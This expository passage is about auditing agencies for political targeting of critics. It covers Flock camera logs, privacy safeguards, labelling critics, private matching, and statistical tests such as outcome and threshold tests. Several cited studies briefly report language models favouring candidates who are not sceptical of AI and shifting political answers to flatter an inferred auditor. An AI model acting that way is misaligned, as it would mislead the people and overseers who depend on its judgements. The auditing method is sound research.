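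Van Pelt himself suggests an innocent explanation, that the software may gather entries from several databases that are not always all available. Many of the replacements had the same stated reason and number of networks as the entries they replaced, so the software might have been choosing among near-duplicates. Van Pelt is a party to the dispute, his evidence comes from two departments' public logs, and he has not confirmed that the fuller network logs change in the same way. If witnesses had signed each day's log, they could have shown whether the underlying record was changing or only the public copy.

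#### The reforms of August 2026

Flock announced new rules on 13 August 2026, after reports that dozens of officers had used its cameras to follow partners, former partners and others for personal reasons. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out the main changes:

- The default period for keeping plate data falls from 30 days to seven, with an "Evidence Mode" for preserving data needed in active investigations. Existing customers keep their current periods.
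- By the end of the year, every police customer must use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal searches to the agency's own administrator. The system will suspend some users until the administrator has reviewed their activity.
- Officers must enter a case code for every search, except in emergencies, which the system will flag for review.
- Cities can choose the types of offence for which other agencies may search their cameras.

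Agencies can still keep plate data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The ACLU (2026) called the shorter default a possible step forward, but warned that Evidence Mode could make things worse if it preserved everything a search touched. It said officers had got past an earlier filter by typing "hehehe" as the reason. It added that nobody independent had tested the audit tool, so the resulting arrests could represent 95 per cent of the offenders or 5 per cent. EFF wants police to get a warrant before searching past data, and said nothing prevents Flock from reversing the reforms if customers leave for a competitor.

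Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, was less hostile. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes him calling the changes "better than the opposite". It also reports that the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after Flock's audit function, which was still voluntary at the time, alerted the department to misuse.

The tool is better suited to catching a stalker than to detecting political targeting. An officer who looks up a former partner every night stands out from colleagues. If a chief orders the whole department to look up protesters, those searches may look normal, and the administrator who receives any alert works for the chief. Langley's announcement also did not mention restoring the names and plates to the network logs.

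Deleting plate data sooner protects drivers, but it makes searches harder to check unless the log records what each one found. In Redwood City, California, unauthorised users searched the police database at least 99 times over two years. The Almanac reports that neither the police nor Flock could tell whether those searches had returned any images from the city's cameras. Logging the number of results for each search would have shown this without keeping the images.

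### Privacy, evasion and secrecy

The Flock leaks support the objection that a record of everyone an agency considered is itself a dossier. A leaked decision log could be more damaging, because it would show that the government once suspected a named person of fraud. Sealed copies reduce the risk of a leak, and so does using codes instead of names in the agency's working copy. The system should also record each time someone reads the log.

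Researchers can analyse the coded entries in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and staff check every result before it leaves the room. A panel outside the agency should approve the projects. The staff should check only whether a result identifies someone, because an agency that can reject embarrassing findings will be tempted to call them privacy risks.

Totals are enough for the public, but they can still identify people or organizations. Suppose a charity regulator publishes one table showing 41 inspections in a county and another showing 40 when animal charities are excluded. If the county has only one animal charity, anyone who compares the tables can tell that it was inspected. The usual remedy is to merge small groups and check each new table against those already published.

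The regulator can't publish separate figures for critics, because it should have no list of them. It can publish how many cases came from routine scoring, from tips and from ministers' offices, and what share of each group inspectors visited. Journalists could then ask about a sudden rise in cases from ministers' offices without the figures identifying anyone.

#### Rules that help evaders

Agencies also argue that publishing their selection rules would teach people to avoid detection. This is true of exact thresholds. If a regulator announces that it checks foreign donations above £10,000, a fraudster will split a £12,000 donation in two. Publishing a general description carries much less of this risk. Telling charities that late accounts attract inspections may persuade more of them to file on time, which the regulator wants anyway.

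The agency can therefore publish the kinds of information it uses straight away and release the exact weights and thresholds later, perhaps when it retires a rule or after three years, whichever comes first. It should publish a hash of the full rule on the day it takes effect. The law should fix the release date, since a minister who has to approve the release can postpone it indefinitely.

Delayed release has two drawbacks. A new rule often resembles the old one, so releasing the old one may still help some evaders. If a government adopts a biased rule two years before an election, voters will not see it until a year after the vote. Inspectors and the opposition's representatives should therefore be able to read the full rule from the first day, under a duty of confidence.

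#### Secrecy that protects the innocent

Keeping tax and police records secret can help protect people from targeting. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, partly because the Nixon administration had tried to use them against its enemies. Police secrecy can spare someone from public suspicion when an investigation finds nothing.

A rule that protects taxpayers' privacy also hides what officials did to them. An agency should not be able to withhold a critic's log entry from her by citing her own privacy. It may have a reason to wait while it is still investigating, but after a fixed period, such as two years, it should need a judge's approval to extend the delay.

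Comparators' records are harder to disclose, because the comparators have not agreed to share them and may not know a dispute exists. A judge can appoint an independent expert to read the files with names included and report how each case differed from the critic's, identifying the comparators only by codes. The critic's lawyer could then question the expert's method without learning who the comparators were. But in a small field, the lawyer may recognise a charity from its income and the date of its last inspection.

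### Estonia's Data Tracker

HaveIBeenFlocked gave the public a crude way to find out whether police had searched for a plate, but a suspect could use it to check on an investigation. A safer service would verify each person's identity and show only searches about that person.

Through Estonia's Data Tracker (Andmejälgija), a service on the state's online portal, residents can see which public bodies have used their data in the connected registers, and when. They do not need to suspect anything beforehand or get a court order. Someone who finds a lookup by an agency she has never dealt with can ask that agency to explain it.

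The tracker covers only registers that have joined it, so an empty page does not prove that nobody viewed a person's data. It generally identifies the institution rather than the individual official. Authorities can also withhold lookups related to criminal investigations or national security, which are among those a targeted critic would most want to see. A better rule for a decision log would be to disclose hidden lookups automatically once the investigation ends.

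A critic who could read every log entry about herself would still see only what happened to her. If a model scores 100,000 people overnight, each of them will see the same uninformative entry. People could learn more by pooling their entries. Suppose 200 government critics and 200 neighbours do this and find that the tax authority has looked up 60 of the critics but only 9 of the neighbours. That would justify asking for an audit if the organisers had chosen both groups before anyone checked their entries. If they had appealed for volunteers instead, the critics who came forward might mostly be those who had already found something worrying.

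## Running the audit

An auditor who has the log still needs to decide who counts as a critic, and should do so before seeing whom the agency inspected. Someone who already knows the outcomes may unintentionally choose a definition that fits them.

### Labelling the critics

A body that the government doesn't control, such as a national audit office or a university, should fix the definition and the sources in advance. It can use party membership rolls, donation records and public statements, as far as the law allows. For example, a charity might count as a critic if it publicly opposed a government policy at least three times in the previous two years, or if one of its directors gave more than £1,000 to an opposition party. The statements and donations must predate the charity's selection for inspection, because an inspection can lead a neutral charity to oppose the government. The body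 should also label the government's allies, so that the auditor can check for favouritism.

Two people should label each organisation separately, without knowing whether inspectors visited it, and a third should settle disagreements. The inspector general who reviewed the Tea Party cases told Congress that his staff had found no objective way to label groups by their politics. A written labelling rule won't remove that difficulty, but it lets other people label the same files and count how often they agree. The body should publish a hash of the finished labels before it receives any outcomes, so that nobody can change them afterwards without being detected.

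Some labels will still be wrong, which usually makes targeting look milder than it was. In the example of 100,000 organisations, inspectors visited 61 of the 2,000 critics and 939 of the 98,000 others. The table shows what an auditor would see if some labels were wrong but the errors were unrelated to which organisations were inspected.

| Labelling errors | Organisations labelled as critics | Share of them inspected | Share of the rest inspected | Ratio |
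|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 3.05% | 0.96% | 3.2 |
| Misses 30% of critics | 1,400 | 3.05% | 0.97% | 3.1 |
| Wrongly labels 1% of others | 2,980 | 2.36% | 0.96% | 2.5 |
| Both of the above | 2,380 | 2.19% | 0.97% | 2.3 |
| Wrongly labels 5% of others | 6,900 | 1.56% | 0.96% | 1.6 |

The fraction of the real gap that an auditor sees equals the share of labelled organisations that really are critics minus the share of unlabelled ones that are. With both kinds of error, these shares are 58.8 and 0.6 per cent, so the auditor sees 58 per cent of the real gap, or 1.22 percentage points instead of 2.09.

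Wrongly labelling 1 per cent of non-critics as critics does far more damage than missing 30 per cent of the critics, because non-critics outnumber critics by 49 to 1. The definition of a critic should therefore be strict. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) is about a similar problem in lending audits, which arises when researchers have to estimate a borrower's race from a surname and address.

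Labelling errors that do depend on inspections can create a false gap in inspection rates. Suppose an agency inspects 1 per cent of 2,000 critics and 1 per cent of everyone else. If the labellers find critics through news stories about inspections, they might identify all 20 inspected critics but only half of the other 1,980. They would then calculate that the agency had inspected 20 out of 1,010 critics, or about 2 per cent, and wrongly conclude that critics were twice as likely as others to be inspected.

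#### Matching labels to the log in private

The agency must not receive the labels, but an auditor who asked it for the files of 2,000 named organisations would reveal the labels. The simplest solution is for the auditor to copy the whole log and match it to the labels on a computer the agency can't access.

This won't work if the law bars the labelling body from reading the log. Sending the agency hashes of the critics' register numbers instead could reveal who the critics are, because the agency could hash all 100,000 numbers on its register and see which matched. A safer method, private set intersection, encrypts the numbers with two secret keys and gives the same result whichever key is applied first.

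Suppose the number 5 stands for one critic. The labelling body raises it to a secret power, 3, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder, 10. The agency does the same to the 10 with its own secret power, 7, and gets 14. If the agency had gone first, it would have turned the 5 into 17, and the labelling body would have turned the 17 into 14. Real systems use much larger numbers, so that nobody can find the secret powers by trial and error.

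The labelling body locks its list of critics and sends it to the agency, which adds its own lock and returns the list in a random order. The agency also locks the register number on every log entry, attaches the score band and the outcome, and sends the entries to the labelling body, which adds its own lock to each number. The body can now count how many critics in each band were inspected without knowing which critics they were. The agency learns only how many names were on the list.

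The agency should refuse very short lists, because a list of one name would reveal that organisation's record. The agency could also supply false entries, so the auditor should check the totals against the copy of the log held outside the agency.

### Comparing organisations with similar scores

The auditor can now work out how many critics would have received a visit if inspectors had treated them like other organisations in the same score band. In both worlds, inspectors visited 800 of the 5,000 organisations in the high band (16 per cent) and 200 of the 95,000 in the low band (0.2105 per cent).

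| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to high-band critics | 360 × 16% = 57.6 | 100 × 16% = 16.0 |
| Expected visits to low-band critics | 1,640 × 0.2105% = 3.5 | 1,900 × 0.2105% = 4.0 |
| Total expected | 61.1 | 20.0 |
| Actual visits to critics | 61 | 61 |
| Standard deviation | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Distance from the expected total | 0 standard deviations | 9.9 standard deviations |

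The standard deviation measures how much the number of inspected critics would vary by chance. To calculate it, the auditor multiplies four numbers for each band: the number of critics, the inspection rate, one minus that rate, and the number of non-critics divided by one less than the size of the band. For World B, this gives:

- high band: 100 × 0.16 × 0.84 × (4,900 ÷ 4,999) = 13.17
- low band: 1,900 × 0.002105 × 0.997895 × (93,100 ÷ 94,999) = 3.91

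The two variances add up to 17.09, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 4.13. The actual total is 41 higher than expected, which is 9.9 standard deviations. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard deviations in about one audit in 20 and more than three in about one in 370, but practically never 9.9. This is called a Mantel–Haenszel test, and anyone with a spreadsheet can run it.

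Bands that are too wide can produce a false alarm. Suppose inspectors visit 60 per cent of the top 1,000 organisations in the high band and 5 per cent of the other 4,000, which still makes 800 visits. If 60 of World B's 100 high-band critics were in the top 1,000, inspectors who treated critics like everyone else would visit 38 of them. An auditor using a single high band would expect 16 and might suspect targeting. The auditor can avoid this by using narrower bands, or by comparing each critic with the organisations ranked just above and below it.

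An auditor should also ask whether something missing from the log could explain the result. By a standard result in statistics, a single unrecorded factor could explain the whole 14-fold gap in World B's low band only if it was at least 14 times as common among critics and made a visit at least 14 times as likely. A tip-off might have an effect that strong, which is another reason to log how each case entered the pool.

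### Testing the score itself

World A passes this comparison perfectly, but so would a regulator that had built politics into its scores. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) defines one kind of fairness as equal average treatment of two groups when "legitimate factors" are held equal. The auditor therefore has to establish whether the score is a legitimate factor.

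*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) warns that an auditor may see discrimination where there is none by leaving out a factor that properly influenced the decisions, or miss real discrimination by controlling for a stand-in for group membership. Its example of the second mistake is the Duke Power Company, which from 1955 required a high-school diploma for promotion. The diploma had little to do with the work, but the rule kept out many Black employees. A study that compared only people with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap, because it would have treated the unfair rule as a fair explanation. Comparing critics only with other organisations that have the same score can also hide bias in the score.

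The researchers' solution is to estimate each person's risk from all the available information, then compare how often officials act against members of each group who have the same estimated risk. They also test how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, defining risk as the chance that someone was carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who had the same estimated risk. The gaps were substantially larger than in an ordinary analysis that controlled for every recorded factor.

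A charity auditor could use past inspections to estimate each charity's risk of a serious violation. These estimates would inherit any bias in the inspections, so the best data come from inspections of charities that the regulator chose at random, provided inspectors examined each one equally thoroughly.

#### Rerunning the model without suspect inputs

If the agency has archived the model, the auditor can test the inputs directly. Suppose World A's regulator used foreign donations as an input, and removing that input reduces the number of critics in the top 5,000 from 360 to 130. At the same inspection rates, inspectors would have visited about 25 critics instead of 61, so the input accounts for about 36 of those 61 visits.

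The auditor can remove an input in two ways. The first is to give every organisation the same value for it and rerun the archived model, which measures how much that model relied on it. The second is to retrain the model without it, which shows what the agency could have built instead. If the retrained model predicts violations just as well, the agency will struggle to justify the input. If it predicts them much worse, the agency has a better defence, though the auditor should still check who proposed the input and when.

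Removing one input may achieve little if others carry the same information. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested this with anonymised résumés for 98 jobs. The versions differed only in the line listing the candidate's languages, but every model the researchers tested treated the four ethnic groups associated with those languages differently. An auditor can check for this problem by training a simple program to predict the critic labels from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the model could still have distinguished critics from other people.

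#### Feeding the model paired files

An auditor can also give the archived model two copies of a file that differ only in a sign of political affiliation. Researchers have long studied employers this way, sending them matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the method to test language models for race and gender bias, using 6,007 real job postings and four sets of invented candidates for each.

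At a charity regulator, the auditor might take 500 real files and make two versions of each that differ by one sentence in the annual report. In one version, the sentence criticises the housing minister. In the other, it discusses housing at the same length without criticising anyone. Suppose the model selects only the critical version in 38 pairs, only the neutral version in 12, and treats both versions alike in the other 450. If the criticism made no difference, the 50 uneven pairs should split roughly in half, and a split at least as lopsided as 38 to 12 would happen by chance about once in 3,300 tests.

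An auditor who compares only two versions can't tell whether the model reacted to the criticism or to the mention of a minister. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* by writing four versions of each résumé, in which the candidate trusted AI, was sceptical of it, mentioned it neutrally or didn't mention it. All seven models preferred the neutral version to the sceptical one, by 16 to 81 percentage points (wins minus losses), even though the sceptical version was professional in tone and asked only for checks and human oversight. An audit of targeting should likewise include a version that praises the minister and one with no politics.

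Mao and colleagues made the models choose between two résumés because models tended to rate nearly all résumés highly. They also ran each comparison in both orders, since a model may favour whichever document comes first. The auditor should instead copy the agency's procedure. If the agency's model scores one file at a time, a preference that appears only in head-to-head comparisons may never have affected a selection. A difference in scores may not have affected a selection either, unless it moved a file across the cut-off.

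Several recent studies give an auditor reason to expect that language models will react to political signs:

- Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on real parliamentary motions and found a bias against right-wing conservative parties.
- *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped politicians' names within the same sentences, in six languages. The models' judgements of whether a sentence was positive or negative changed with the name, and tended to be more positive for politicians on the left than for those on the right.
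- *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) told AI agents that their user was a Republican. The first sources they cited moved to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Of the six models, only GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed a clear effect on their own.
- Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that clues to people's identity in their writing changed models' answers, including on government benefits.

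None of these studies asked a model to choose whom to inspect, so an auditor can't use their results to determine whether a particular system is biased against a government's critics. The auditor has to test the exact model and prompt the agency used. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) shows how much the prompt can matter. When the researchers told two of the larger models to adopt a left-wing persona, the models flagged more of the hate speech aimed at the left, and a right-wing persona had the opposite effect.

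The test files should go through the agency's normal software, with nothing to suggest an audit. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models changed their political answers for someone who claimed to be a conservative Republican, and changed them less for someone from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. If a model's answers to the same file vary, the auditor should run each version many times and compare the averages.

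Human reviewers can take the same test. In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2024), people asked to set wages for job candidates offered 7.5 per cent less to supporters of the other party. If an agency's reviewers behave like this, replacing a biased model won't be enough to remove the bias.

### Comparing what inspectors find

Another test uses the results of the inspections. If inspectors need less evidence to visit critics than to visit other organisations, they will probably find violations less often when they inspect critics. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, known as an outcome test, to study discrimination in lending.

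The auditor has to define a violation carefully, because counting every fault can hide targeting. In World B, inspectors found some fault at 80 per cent of the 45 low-scoring critics they visited and at 80 per cent of the 155 other low scorers. These rates may match because most charities have something wrong with their paperwork. Suppose inspectors found serious violations at only 4 of the critics (9 per cent) and 47 of the others (30 per cent). This would suggest that they visited critics on weaker grounds. The log should therefore record the type of each violation and the hours spent looking for it.

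#### When the outcome test goes wrong

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains a flaw in the outcome test. Suppose some white drivers have a 1 per cent chance of carrying contraband (illegal goods such as drugs) and the rest have a 75 per cent chance. For Black drivers, the figures are 1 and 50 per cent. Police can tell high-risk drivers from low-risk ones, and search anyone with a chance of at least 10 per cent. They apply the same standard to both races, but their searches succeed 75 per cent of the time for white drivers and 50 per cent for Black drivers. The test would wrongly suggest that police were biased against Black drivers.

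The error arises because the success rate is an average over everyone police searched, while discrimination concerns the threshold, the lowest level of suspicion that leads to a search. Critics may have a different mix of risks from other organisations. If most of the critics' violations are blatant, inspections of critics could succeed more often than inspections of other organisations, even when inspectors use a lower threshold for critics.

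The researchers' remedy, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's mix of risks and the threshold applied to that group. They assume each group's risks follow a flexible type of curve, and look for the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the search and success rates of many police departments at once. They tried this on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

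| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated threshold for Asian drivers was close to that for white drivers, although the success rates alone would suggest bias against Asian drivers. In Raleigh, the threshold test suggested bias against Black drivers, with an estimated threshold of 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. The success rates alone would suggest bias against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16 per cent against 13).

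Simoiu and colleagues also ran their test on days of the week and seasons, where they expected little difference in thresholds, and found little. An auditor could run the same check on odd and even register numbers. But Simoiu and colleagues could not rule out some innocent explanations, such as police using a lower threshold when they suspected a more serious crime.

The threshold test is hard to use for political targeting. An auditor would need to compare three groups (critics, allies and others) across at least five regional offices to have at least as many observations as unknowns. With only critics and others, no number of offices would be enough, and the result would depend partly on the auditor's prior assumptions. Even with three groups, 61 inspected critics are far too few to estimate a separate threshold for each office.

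*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers an easier method. The auditor compares inspection rates and success rates. If inspectors visit critics more often than other organisations but find violations on a smaller share of those visits, they must be using a lower threshold for critics, provided that the proportion of critics at each level of risk either keeps rising or keeps falling as risk rises. This condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops.

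The combined test can fail if critics' risks are much more spread out than those of other organisations. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which police searched one group more often and found contraband less often, yet applied a lower threshold to the other group. Serious violations in World B's low band meet both parts of the test, so an auditor could report them as good evidence of a double standard. If the two comparisons disagree, the test is inconclusive and the auditor has to rely on the individual files.

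### When only a few critics matter

A government may care about only a handful of its opponents. Suppose there are 20 prominent critics and the regulator inspects 1 per cent of all organisations at random. The chance that it inspects none of the 20 is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. It therefore has an 18 per cent chance of inspecting at least one, a 1.7 per cent chance of inspecting two or more, and a 0.1 per cent chance of inspecting three or more.

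One inspection is not evidence of targeting on its own, and two may not be either. If 5 of the 20 critics are in the high band, where inspectors visit 16 per cent of organisations, and the rest are in the low band, the chance of two or more inspections rises from 1.7 per cent to about 20 per cent. The auditor should therefore use each critic's own score when calculating this chance.

The count can also miss serious targeting. If the regulator were ten times as likely to inspect a prominent critic as anyone else, there would still be a 39 per cent chance that it inspected fewer than two of the 20 in a year. The count could also miss an official who wanted to ruin one opponent, since a single inspection would be enough.

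With so few people, the auditor should examine each case individually. A replay shows whether the system would have selected this critic without human intervention, and the auditor can run it again without the suspect inputs. The auditor can also read any overrides, check whether someone searched for the critic's name before the case began, and compare her with the 50 organisations ranked above her and the 50 below. If inspectors visited none of those 100, the agency needs to explain why they visited her. A documented complaint about missing money might be a good explanation, if the agency also follows up such complaints about others.

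### Testing more than once

An auditor who tests every month will eventually see a false alarm. If the alarm level is 5 per cent, an honest agency has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test. If each month's data are separate, it has a 46 per cent chance of failing at least one test in a year. Trying ten definitions of "critic" also makes a false alarm more likely, so the auditor should choose one main definition and one main test in advance.

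Chugg and colleagues offer a way to keep monitoring an agency without this problem. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the agency is unfair. At each step, the auditor takes a critic and another organisation from the same score band and bets, for example, half the money that inspectors visited the critic rather than the other organisation. The money grows by half if they visited only the critic, falls by half if they visited only the other organisation, and stays the same if they visited both or neither.

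If the agency is fair, the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the £1 reaches £100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the auditor keeps betting. If a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is acceptable, the target is £20. Reaching £100 would take 12 uneven pairs in a row in which inspectors visited only the critic, or 14 such pairs and one that went the other way. The auditor can change the stake between rounds, as long as each bet comes before its result.

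This also suits a regulator that retrains its model during the year, because the auditor doesn't have to start again. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step approach for auditors who can only send questions to a working system, aiming for a reliable answer in as few questions as possible.

#### Choosing the alarm level

A lower alarm level means fewer false accusations but more missed cases. Suppose 5 agencies out of 100 target critics. A test with a 5 per cent alarm level might catch 4 of them but would also flag about 5 of the 95 honest agencies, so more than half the alarms would be false. At 1 per cent, it might catch only 3 but would flag only about 1 honest agency.

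Two significance thresholds make sense. If a result is significant at the 5 per cent level, the auditor could read a sample of files in confidence, which takes few resources and harms nobody if the agency is innocent. A public accusation should require evidence from the files and a much stronger result, perhaps one significant at the 0.1 per cent level.

Officials who know the alarm level can try to stay under it. If World B's auditor raised the alarm only at three standard deviations, the regulator could inspect 12 extra critics every year without triggering it. Testing four years of data together would cut that to about 6 a year, because extra inspections add up faster than chance variation. The auditor should test the running total as well as each year's figures.

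### Which missing fields disable which tests

| Missing from the log | Test the auditor can't run properly | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that nobody selected | Comparison within score bands, and the odds for a small group | Compare violation rates among inspected organisations |
| Permanent case identifier | Any test that uses critic labels | Match by name, with more errors |
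| Entry route | Separating routine cases from ones that somebody requested | Ask officials and search their emails |
| Score and rank on the day | Comparison within score bands | Recalculate the scores, if the original data and model survive |
| Input data | Rerunning the model without suspect inputs | Feed the model invented paired files |
| Model, code or prompt | Replay, reruns and paired files | See whether critics scored higher, without learning why |
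| Seed | Replay of a random draw | Check whether critics come up too often over many draws |
| Overrides | Telling biased software from biased reviewers | Replay the selection and compare it with the final list |
| Type of violation and hours spent | Outcome and threshold tests | Compare selection rates |
| Date and time of each step | Month-by-month monitoring, and checking that criticism came before selection | Compare yearly totals |
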